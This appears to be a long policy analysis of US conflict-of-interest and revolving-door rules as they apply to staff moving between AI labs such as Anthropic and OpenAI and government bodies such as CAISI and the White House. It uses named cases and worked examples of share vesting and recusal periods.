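Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, agencies can borrow staff from universities, nonprofit research organizations and state or local governments, normally for up to two years, extendable to four. Borrowed staff can stay on their home institution's payroll while the agency reimburses it. For-profit companies can't lend staff under this law, so an AI lab could not use it to place an engineer at the White House.

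Buchanan directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, the center's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought Buchanan in to work on AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

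The newspaper traced a connection to Anthropic in three steps:

- CSET received $97 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, between 2019 and 2021. This was almost all of its funding.
- The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.
- Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million, in early 2021.

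Buchanan helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to several agencies that borrowed AI staff might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and noted that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts.

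The documents are weak evidence that Moskovitz influenced the chip policy. They contain no reported request from him or Anthropic, which had no product on the market when Buchanan joined the White House. Many people with no tie to Moskovitz or Anthropic also wanted to restrict chip sales to China. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often pay for the work of people who already agree with them. The government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's White House salary, so the foundation's grants did not end up covering it.

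Still, the case shows a gap in the rules. Section 208 applies to borrowed staff, so Buchanan had to consider whether a decision would affect Georgetown's finances. He had no similar duty concerning a Georgetown donor or a company the donor had invested in. A disclosure form wouldn't have revealed the link either, because filers name the employer that pays them, not its donors. Agencies could ask borrowed staff to name any donor that supplies a large part of the budget of their home institution or center. This would have disclosed Open Philanthropy's funding, though readers would still have had to find out about Moskovitz's investment themselves.

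In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. His foundation is therefore still connected to Anthropic, but he no longer stands to profit personally.

### Executives in the Army Reserve and the US Tech Force

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their civilian jobs, and the Army planned for them to serve about 120 hours a year as technology advisers.

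By law, a reserve officer who has no other federal job is a special government employee while on active duty solely for training. The executives could therefore keep their salaries and shares. Fifteen days is also far below the 60-day threshold for the one-year lobbying ban.

Section 208 still applies to such officers. Weil could not have advised the Army on a contract with OpenAI, which won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million within days of his commission. General advice is harder to judge. An OpenAI executive who recommends that the Army use language models more hasn't named a supplier, but only a few companies could provide the most capable models. Section 208 would probably cover a specific plan to buy those models, because it would affect so few companies, but not a lecture on what they can do.

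The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025, offers full-time work instead. It aims to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years. Most are early in their careers, but partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia, can also nominate experienced managers, who take leave from their jobs.

Someone who works full time for two years can't be a special government employee, so these managers come under the ordinary rules. Their company is not allowed to supplement their government pay. They remain employees of the company while on leave, so section 208 continues to treat the company's financial interests as theirs. An OGE exemption lets people on leave from a university work on general policy affecting it, but there is no equivalent for people on leave from a company.

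Even a small shareholding in a private lab would require the manager to recuse or get a waiver. Unvested shares are harder to deal with, because employees normally earn them by staying at the company. If the shares keep vesting during two years of leave, the company is arguably paying the manager for government work, which section 209 forbids. It is safer to stop the vesting when the leave begins and resume it if the manager returns. But the manager would still have a job and unvested shares to go back to, and so would have good reason not to upset the company while in government.

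## Collin Burns and the US AI testing center: hiring from the labs

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the government's AI testing center. The department replaced him within days. Burns had left Anthropic for the job, unlike the managers in the previous section, who were on leave from their companies. A former Trump administration adviser said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take it.

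Ethics rules bar someone hired from an AI lab from working on matters involving his old employer for a time, and usually require him to sell his shares in it. But according to press reports, Burns lost the job simply because he had worked at Anthropic, which selling shares could not have changed.

### What CAISI does and whom it needs

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It tests whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. It also compares American models with foreign ones and checks the foreign ones for hidden weaknesses. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties.

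The tests of American models depend on voluntary agreements. The center announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to try.

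The result of such a test depends partly on the tester. A model may fail at a task with a simple prompt and succeed when it has better tools, more computing time or different instructions. A tester who doesn't know this may wrongly report that the model lacks a dangerous ability. People who have built frontier models are more likely to know what to try, and to notice when a company's explanation of a result doesn't make sense.

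Most of those people work for the companies that CAISI tests. When the center advertised on USAJOBS, the federal job site, for someone to manage its partnerships with the labs, NIST cited "a severe shortage of candidates" that allowed it to use a faster hiring procedure. Pay is modest by industry standards. In December 2025 NIST offered AI research scientists between $120,579 and $195,200 a year. The center's whole budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

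### Two accounts of Burns's removal

The Commerce Department's version appeared first, on April 23, in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The article reported that the department had picked Burns but selected someone else while he was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

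The Washington Post's account, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), differs on two points. Its anonymous sources said that Burns had started work on Monday and that the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration over military use of its models. One source said that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance.

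The accounts conflict less than they seem. New federal employees often spend their first days on paperwork and training, so Burns could have started on Monday and still been in "onboarding" on Thursday. The Post's sources said officials asked him to resign, which makes sense only if he already held the job. The Daily Signal, which published Mitchell's article, first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI and later changed the text.

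The department's statement gives no reason, so it doesn't contradict the Post's explanation. That explanation also fits the timing, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk about six weeks earlier. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, also noted that unnamed officials said they had not known about the appointment. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but the department has offered no other explanation.

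Dean Ball, the former adviser who mentioned the stock, wrote that Burns had moved across the country for the job and been "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". Ball gave no figure for the stock. Burns had been at Anthropic since December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile that MeriTalk cited, so he had probably earned only part of any shares the company had promised him. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $380 billion and that investors expected it to go public.

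Fall, who came from the research nonprofit MITRE, didn't stay long either. He resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but in April the department had called him simply "the next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

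### What the rules ask of a recruit from a lab

**Vested shares** belong to the employee, who can keep them after leaving the lab. Section 208 lets a new official hold them if she stays out of matters that would directly affect the lab. A junior researcher who tests only Chinese models might be able to do that, but a director could not, because the job includes agreements with five companies and standards that affect all of them. When an official can't stay out of such matters, the agency can order her to sell the shares.

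An employee who quits normally loses any unvested shares under the terms of the company's stock plan, regardless of ethics law. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the risks of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He did not go to work for the government, but an employee who left for CAISI at that point would have lost just as much.

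The one-year impartiality rule covers a recruit's former employer even if the recruit has sold every share in it. Burns would have had to stay out of work on Anthropic's agreement until about April 2027 unless the department authorized him to take part. The rule no longer covered OpenAI, because he had left more than a year earlier, but any OpenAI shares he still owned would have kept him out of its tests too.

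This was a serious limitation for a director in April 2026. Anthropic had just developed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave only about 40 organizations access. Concern about Mythos was pushing the White House toward testing new models before release, and the head of the testing center would have needed special permission to work on Mythos.

**Outside pay.** Section 209 of the criminal code forbids anyone except the government to pay an executive-branch employee for government work. Both the payer and the employee commit a crime. The law makes exceptions for state and local governments and for special government employees. For an ordinary CAISI employee, it works like this:

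- The lab may not top up her federal salary, and neither may a charity that wants the government to have better testers.
- She may stay in the lab's pension plan, because the statute lets people remain in a former employer's genuine benefit plans.
- She may collect a bonus that she had already earned at the lab, since it pays for past work.
- The lab may not promise to make up her lost shares in return for her time in government.

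In the early 1980s Boeing paid five employees a total of $485,000 as they left for government jobs, to soften the cut in pay. The Supreme Court ruled in *Crandon v. United States* (1990) that the payments were legal because none of the five was a government employee when Boeing made them. A lab could therefore let a departing researcher keep some unvested shares if it completed the arrangement before she took office, though she would then have more shares to sell. If the lab did this as a special favor, the shares would probably count as an extraordinary payment, and she would have to avoid the lab's tests and contracts for two years instead of one.

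### What two years in government would cost

Burns's figures are not public, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose an engineer leaves a privately held lab on April 30, 2027, and starts at CAISI the next day.

- She has worked at the lab for 16 months. It promised her shares now worth $9 million, which vest evenly over four years, so $3 million has vested and $6 million has not.
- The lab paid her $500,000 a year. CAISI pays her $195,200.
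- She stays in government for exactly two years, and the share price doesn't change.

She loses the whole $6 million on the day she leaves. If she had stayed at the lab for those two years, $4.5 million of it would have vested and she would have earned $609,600 more in salary. Government service therefore costs her about $5.1 million before tax, 13 times what the government pays her over the two years. CAISI could not make up the difference, since her original $9 million grant is nearly as large as the center's annual budget.

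The other $3 million is still hers, but a private lab can usually restrict sales, as SpaceX did before its listing. Suppose this one allows sales only in October, with a limit of $2 million per person each year. Her time at CAISI then looks like this:

| Period | Shares she still holds | Can she work on AI policy that directly affects the lab? | Can she test the lab's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2027 | $3 million | No | No |
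| November 2027 to April 2028 | $1 million | No | No |
| May to October 2028 | $1 million | No | No; the impartiality year is over, but section 208 still applies |
| November 2028 to April 2029 | None | Yes | Yes |

She can do her whole job for only the last six of her 24 months. If she could sell everything before her first day, she could work on policy for the full two years and on the lab's models for the second year.

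A rising share price would make the problem worse. If the price doubled before the first sale, she would have made $3 million on a company that her own agency was testing, and she would still hold $4 million of shares after selling the $2 million allowed. The buyer may also be the lab itself, in which case she would be taking a large payment from a company her colleagues evaluate, although most of the suspicion would go away if the lab offered every shareholder the same price.

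She would have trouble getting an ethics waiver like David Sacks's, which relied on his remaining stakes being a small share of his wealth. A $3 million stake is 1 percent of a $300 million fortune but may be most of what an engineer owns, so a rich investor can pass the test more easily than the technical specialists CAISI has trouble hiring.

She could avoid most of these problems by selling her shares before she starts, if she could find a buyer and the lab agreed. But she would give up the tax benefit of a certificate of divestiture, which only people already in office can get. She could also give the shares away or wait until October to start.

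### What outsiders can check

The public usually cannot find out whether CAISI's testers own shares in the labs, because their financial disclosure reports are confidential. The manager of CAISI's partnerships with frontier labs files Form 450, the confidential report. USAJOBS notices also asked for a confidential report from a researcher on the security of AI agents, an evaluator of biological models, a cyber evaluator and an applied systems researcher. NIST required one from a biologist leading tests on chemical and biological risks.

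These employees can earn a lot by federal standards and still not have to file public financial disclosure reports, because the filing threshold applies to basic pay, which excludes the supplement for expensive cities. The threshold was $150,160 in 2025. A researcher in Washington, where the supplement was 33.94 percent, had basic pay of about $134,400 on a total salary of $180,000. Some of the center's best-paid specialists could exceed the threshold.

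| Person | Usual report | What the public can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Probably Form 278e | The names of assets and a broad range for each value, on request |
| Evaluator, or manager of lab partnerships | Form 450 in the notices above | Nothing |
| Guest researcher who is not a federal employee | Normally neither | Nothing |

The last row matters because NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest research and nonprofit partnerships among the ways experts can help. The main conflict-of-interest statutes apply to government employees, so NIST would have to write equivalent limits into its agreements with outsiders who never become employees.

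Confidential reports help the agency's ethics officers, who can see that a tester owns shares in Anthropic and keep her from testing its models. Since Form 450 leaves out dollar values, an officer considering a waiver would have to ask for them separately.

Burns probably left no public disclosure report, since he was gone long before the 30-day deadline. Fall served long enough for a report to come due, so a citizen could ask for his. A request has to name the official, which makes it harder to ask about the three senior CAISI officials the administration planned to move to the White House in October 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that nobody had disclosed their names.

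Outsiders could still check the center's results for favoritism if they could read them. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed had stopped. The center has still posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. But neither the assessment nor the guide would show whether a former employee of an American lab had been lenient with that lab.

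### Do strict rules keep experts out?

The case for looser rules starts with the shortage of people who know how frontier models work. If CAISI can't hire them, it will miss dangerous abilities or depend on the labs to point them out. An honest tester with a conflict of interest might protect the public better than an independent one who doesn't know where to look. Strict rules also impose an enormous cost on recruits, as the example shows.

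Most of that cost, however, comes from leaving the lab rather than from ethics rules. The engineer would lose the same $6 million if she left for a teaching job. Relaxing section 208 would let her keep the $3 million she had already earned, along with any growth in its value. To prevent the larger loss, Congress would have to change section 209 so that her shares could keep vesting while she worked for the government. The lab would then be giving her $187,500 in shares every month, more than 11 times her federal pay, while her agency decided whether the lab's models were dangerous.

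Even vested shares give a tester a strong reason to hope for a good result. If a critical finding delayed a release and took 1 percent off the lab's value, a $3 million stake would lose $30,000, or almost two months of her federal salary. Many people would report the finding anyway. But the public can't see which testers have such stakes or read most of the tests, so it would have to trust the testers to be honest. A small stake would be easier to tolerate at an agency that published everything.

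Section 208 may also miss a conflict that matters at CAISI. A tester who owns shares in one lab could gain if a rival's model did badly, but that effect may be too speculative for the law to cover. The same difficulty arises with Emil Michael's Perplexity shares. Because only a handful of labs compete, it would be safer to keep her off the rivals' tests until she has sold her shares.

On this evidence, the stronger position is that people who run the tests or interpret the results should own no shares in any lab. The rule can be looser for people who only teach methods. An engineer who stays on a lab's payroll could spend a few weeks as a special government employee showing CAISI how to get the most out of a model, as long as she did not judge her own company's product. Labs could help by letting everyone who leaves sell vested shares promptly at the latest price. It would then be hard to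 call the sale a reward for entering government, since all departing employees would have the same right.

CAISI can also recruit people who left a lab some time ago. In April 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, the Biden administration made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions, but he had left in early 2021 to found a research nonprofit, so the impartiality rule no longer covered OpenAI. More recently, he had been a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, and he stepped down to take the government job. Ethics officials could reasonably have kept him away from Anthropic's tests for a year, but he did not have to give up a salary and unvested shares at a lab to join.

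Christiano's appointment drew objections too. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff opposed it because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Neither that complaint nor the reported one against Burns was about money. Disclosure and recusal can address a financial interest, but not distrust of a recruit's opinions or former colleagues. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House rather than a lab, but her later job at Anthropic also raised suspicion.

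Knowledge of frontier models also goes out of date quickly, so a rule that favored people who had been away for three years would favor people whose knowledge was outdated. Burns's removal may deter people still at a lab more than any ethics rule does. A researcher has to resign and lose unvested shares before starting a job that the White House can take away the same week. The department could reduce that risk by getting the White House's approval before asking anyone to resign. A lab could also promise to take a recruit back and restore the shares if the appointment ended within a month. That promise would be an arrangement for future employment under section 208, so the recruit would have to stay out of matters affecting the lab until the promise expired.

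## From the White House and Commerce to OpenAI and Anthropic: officials who leave for labs

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, later took a job at Anthropic, one of the two labs whose testing agreements she had overseen. At least three officials have since moved from the Trump White House to OpenAI or Anthropic. One of them, Dean Ball, drafted the national AI plan. Section 207, the law on former officials, probably restricts Kelly on one subject for life, but it placed almost no restrictions on Ball.

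| Official | Government post | Left government | Job at the lab | Started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department | February 5, 2025 | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic | After February 2025 |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | August 11, 2025 | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | July 6, 2026 |
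| Thomas Lind | Head of policy, Office of the National Cyber Director | After mid-June 2026 | Cybersecurity and strategic risk, OpenAI | By early October 2026 |
| Sihao Huang | Head of the AI team, OSTP | By September 2026 | Head of frontier compute strategy, Anthropic | September 2026 |

The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) reported Lind's and Huang's moves in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). It based its description of Huang's White House duties on his personal website.

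Ethics offices often give departing officials written advice on what they may do next. No such advice appears to be public for any of the four, so the restrictions described below are based on an analysis of the law and the officials' reported duties, not on official rulings.

### The testing agreements and Kelly

Kelly ran the institute for a year. Her work included reaching the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Each agreement was a specific-party matter, so three of the four bans in section 207 could apply to her:

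- **Permanent ban.** If she took part personally and substantially in the Anthropic agreement, for example by negotiating or approving it, she may never contact a federal agency or court on Anthropic's behalf to influence a decision about it.
- **Two-year ban.** Until February 5, 2027, the same limit applies to other specific-party matters that were pending under her responsibility in her last year, even if a subordinate did all the work. Her responsibility was broad, since NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes the director's job as leadership, management and oversight of the whole institute.
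- **One-year ban.** If her basic pay was above the salary line, then about $195,000, she could not ask her old department for any official action on Anthropic's behalf until February 5, 2026.

The permanent ban lasts only as long as the matter does. By May 2026 the government had renegotiated both agreements. Under the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) regulation, whether a new version is still the same matter depends on how much the facts, parties, issues and confidential information overlap, and on how much time has passed. The new Anthropic agreement has the same parties and much the same purpose, so a cautious lawyer would advise Kelly to stay out of it. A test of a model that Anthropic built after she left government is a harder case, because she never worked on that test but it takes place under an agreement she helped to make.

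This may not matter much to Anthropic. Kelly "works to ensure that AI benefits all humanity", according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, and that doesn't sound like a lobbying job. Section 207 also allows her to explain to her colleagues how government testers choose their tests and what worries them, which could be more useful to a lab than a phone call to the Commerce Department. She isn't allowed to pass on trade secrets, such as what the institute learned about OpenAI's unreleased models.

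### The AI Action Plan and Ball

Ball joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, Dille reported for MeriTalk. In *Know Thyself*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, had asked him to lead the drafting of the AI Action Plan. The White House released the plan on July 23, and Ball left less than three weeks later. He said nobody had pushed him out. He doubted he was the best person to carry out the plan, wanted to write for the public again, and was expecting his first child.

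The plan aimed for American dominance in AI, and two of its three pillars were innovation and infrastructure, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). It set policy for the whole country, and no company was a party to it. That makes it a general policy matter, so the permanent and two-year bans don't cover it.

Sending in comments doesn't make a company a party to a national plan. That includes Anthropic, which wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission to OSTP.

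That leaves the one-year ban, which applies only if Ball's basic pay was above the salary threshold. His pay isn't public. If it was below the threshold, he could have lobbied the White House about his own plan on behalf of any company on August 12, 2025.

If he was above it, he could not seek official action on someone else's behalf from anyone in the Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP, until August 11, 2026. He started at OpenAI on July 6, so the ban would have covered his first 36 days there. It would also have covered his eleven months at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, but only when he spoke to officials on the think tank's behalf rather than his own.

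The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball* notes that Ball was also an adviser at the National Science Foundation (NSF), so that agency may have been off limits to him too. If the NSF employed him and lent him to the White House, section 207 treats him as a former employee of both.

Even during those 36 days, Ball could have told OpenAI's lobbyists whom to call and what to say. He could have called the Pentagon or the Commerce Department himself. He could also have argued OpenAI's case in print, since OGE's regulation generally excludes public commentary from the ban.

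The official who worked on the tests of two companies' models faces a lifelong restriction, but the official who drafted policy for the whole industry does not. Someone who negotiated with one company for the government knows the government's position and could switch sides, like a lawyer who changes clients in the middle of a lawsuit. A national plan has no opposing side to join. It also covers so many subjects that a permanent ban on discussing it with officials would keep its author out of AI policy work. But a company can gain far more from a favorable national policy than from a favorable testing agreement, and the law does little to prevent this.

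### Lind, Huang and the choice of agency

Lind and Huang also worked in the Executive Office of the President. If their salaries were above the line, neither may lobby any part of that office for a new employer for a year after leaving. That year would end by September 2027 for Huang and by early October 2027 for Lind.

Both are still allowed to contact the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models and licenses exports of AI chips. That matters most for Huang, whose work at OSTP included semiconductor policy and whose job at Anthropic is about computing power. Even if he helped write general rules on chip exports, he is allowed to call Commerce officials on Anthropic's behalf, including those who apply the rules, from his first day.

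In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, in a dispute that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. An order aimed at a single company is a specific-party matter, so if Huang worked on it personally and substantially, he is permanently barred from representing Anthropic before the government about it. Published accounts of his duties don't show whether he did.

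### California's working group and Tino Cuéllar

Governor Gavin Newsom set up a group to advise California on frontier AI in September 2024, after vetoing a strict AI safety bill. Its leaders included Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group published its final report in June 2025 and recommended, among other things, that labs disclose more about their safety practices. California passed a law on the subject that September.

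In January 2026 Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Anthropic and the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). He now leads Anthropic's policy work and its relations with governments worldwide.

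Section 207 covers federal service, so it doesn't apply to the working group. California limits lobbying by its own former officials, but those limits probably didn't apply to an outside expert who helped write a report. Even if California had copied the federal rules, little would have changed, because advice on regulating all frontier labs is a general policy matter.

The sequence of jobs doesn't show that Cuéllar favored Anthropic. He wrote the report with other experts, more than a year before he became an executive, and it applied to every large lab. Still, governments rely on groups like this because the members seem independent of the industry. A state could ask members to agree at the start not to take pay from an affected company for a year after they report. That promise would have covered a paid trusteeship in January 2026, but it would have expired in June, two months before Cuéllar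 took the executive job.

### Job talks before an official leaves

The duty to stay out of a prospective employer's matters starts earlier than many people would expect. Under OGE's regulation, it begins when the official

1. contacts a company about a possible job,
2. gives any answer other than a rejection when the company makes the approach, or
3. enters into actual negotiations.

Telling a recruiter "not until I've finished this project" does not count as a rejection. But an official working on general policy that affects a company only as one member of an industry may send that company a résumé and carry on working until it shows interest.

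Suppose a lab's recruiter writes to a White House adviser on March 1, 2027, while she is drafting an order on safety tests for the four or five biggest labs. She replies that she would like to talk in the summer. She should then stop work on the order, since it would directly affect the lab, unless her agency authorizes her to continue. On Wednesday, March 10, she and the lab begin to discuss terms, so Section 208 now applies as well. If she files a public disclosure report, she must also notify her ethics office in writing by Monday, March 15.

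These duties could easily keep an AI adviser from doing most of her work. They also give her a reason not to reply to the lab until she has resigned. That delay is harmless if she is undecided, but less so if she and the lab already have a tacit understanding about a job.

Outsiders can check little of this. The law doesn't require agencies to publish the notices. A public filer's final disclosure report must list any agreement for future employment. If Kelly had to file one, it would show whether she had already accepted a job at Anthropic when she filed, but not when the talks began.

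Ball's account of his move raises no such problem. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he wrote that he had been thinking about joining a lab for a few months when OpenAI asked if he was interested. By then he had been out of government for most of a year. The intervals for Lind and Huang were much shorter. Axios reported in June that Lind planned to leave, and OpenAI confirmed his new job about three and a half months later. Neither company has said when the talks started, and the published reports contain no allegation that either man worked on a matter he should have avoided.

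In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who had led AI safety work at the government's testing center, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Because he stayed in government as a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department, the protection against conflicts of interest has to come from section 208. It treats a foundation's financial interests as those of its directors, so the foundation's large stake in OpenAI counts as his. The foundation announced that Christiano would stay out of all government matters related to OpenAI and out of all model evaluations, including those of rival labs. That goes further than the law clearly requires, and it addresses the chance that an OpenAI director might benefit from a rival's bad result. It also keeps one of the government's most experienced testers from doing the work he knows best.

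### The count of Biden officials in the AI industry

Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. OpenAI has 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and Palantir 3, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

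The group searched for former executive-branch staff at AI companies, judged their seniority from their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly, including not only the labs but also chipmakers, weapons companies that develop AI, lobbying groups, consultants with AI clients and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI startups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir together account for 48 people, less than half of the list.

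The tracker also gives no comparison figures, such as the number of officials who went to banks or law firms. An administration fills about 4,000 political posts, and the group also counts some senior career officials, so 100 people are at most a few percent of those who could have qualified. Targeted searches may have missed people, so the true figure could be higher.

The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep people who joined AI companies out of high-level posts, and it calls the companies' hiring a way to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. It acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed some career officials out of government, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI. A reader can accept the project's count of officials who moved without accepting its claim about motive, because the list alone doesn't show what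 the companies wanted from each person.

The tracker covers only Biden officials, but labs have also hired former Trump officials. According to Cailian Press, Anthropic appointed at least two in 2026 and OpenAI has hired at least three.

### What a lab gets from a former official

Contacts are the most obvious benefit, and OpenAI has advertised for them. Its job notice for someone to lead its dealings with the government on cybersecurity tests said the person would "own the political, policy, and institutional relationships around that work", while technical staff would often handle the tests. The job reports to OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, who was acting under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Another former Pentagon official, Katrina Mulligan, runs the company's national security partnerships with the government.

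A recent official also knows which unpublished plans are under discussion and who opposes them. This knowledge can go out of date within months, so it is most valuable during the cooling-off period. Yet section 207 usually doesn't prohibit a former official from describing an unclassified draft to new colleagues. No public evidence shows that any of the four described a draft this way, but a conversation inside a company would rarely leave such evidence.

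Labs hire other officials for their expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs recruiting from American intelligence agencies because foreign spies are targeting the labs. Lind fits both this pattern and the political one. He held several leadership positions at the National Security Agency, where he specialized in Chinese cyber operations and counterintelligence, according to INSA's *Thomas Lind*. A lab could want that knowledge even if he had no further contact with the White House.

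Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told reporters that labs know the administration can affect their business in many ways, from purchasing to export controls. She thinks they learned from Anthropic's troubles that good relations with the White House are valuable.

Anthropic's experience suggests that hiring officials is an unreliable way to get those relations. According to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, the company recruited several former Biden staffers within a few months, which aggravated Trump officials working on AI. In February 2026 it put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, on its board. Within weeks it was in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, and more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees supported the company, according to Nolan's (2026)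 *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. The export controls followed in June, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

Ball also drew criticism after joining OpenAI. When Ball predicted that the administration would eventually create regulatory risk around the use of Chinese AI models, David Sacks questioned whether he was advocating rules that would benefit his new employer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Ball said he had not been recommending such rules. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* suggested that the quarrel could bring OpenAI more scrutiny.

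These episodes are evidence against the idea that a lab can gain favor by hiring the right person, but they don't show that it never works. The known cases are probably skewed toward failures, because a public insult makes the news and a returned phone call or a softened sentence in a draft order doesn't.

### What the public might get

Some officials who moved to labs argue that such moves benefit the public. Ball wrote that the labs' internal rules will matter more to the future of AI than most people realize, and that he couldn't develop his ideas about them from outside. Duncan argued that officials in general often have more influence over AI governance inside a lab than in government.

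In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, while calling these estimates subjective. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly. If he is right, having another skeptic on the board's safety committee may matter more than any influence the company gains by appointing him.

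The argument is strongest for people with real power over safety decisions or the technical skill to improve them, and weaker for people hired to manage relations with their former agency. Many hires fit both descriptions. Ball's team, for example, works on catastrophic risk and on the relationship between the labs and the federal government.

Ball negotiated some independence. He can publish his newsletter, his posts on X and his forthcoming book without OpenAI's approval, and he may disagree with the company in public, though not about confidential plans or some lawsuits. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* that disagreement would be good. These terms let readers see what Ball thinks, but not whether OpenAI acts on it. When his team started a blog in August, Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that its posts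 would generally express only their authors' views. Christiano proposed a harder test, judging OpenAI and every other developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

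## Rishi Sunak, Ian Hogarth and Cédric O: how Britain and France vet moves to and from AI companies

Britain and France review former officials' jobs at AI labs case by case. A former minister has to describe the job to an independent adviser or authority, which can set conditions and publish them. When Elizabeth Kelly and Dean Ball went to work for AI labs, US law did not require anyone to approve the jobs or publish advice about them.

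Britain vetted Rishi Sunak, its former prime minister, in 2025 before he became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. France set conditions on the consulting firm of Cédric O, a former digital minister, in 2022, and he co-founded the AI lab Mistral the following year. Both men's conditions covered some work that US law does not restrict, but neither country has found them easy to enforce.

### The British rules

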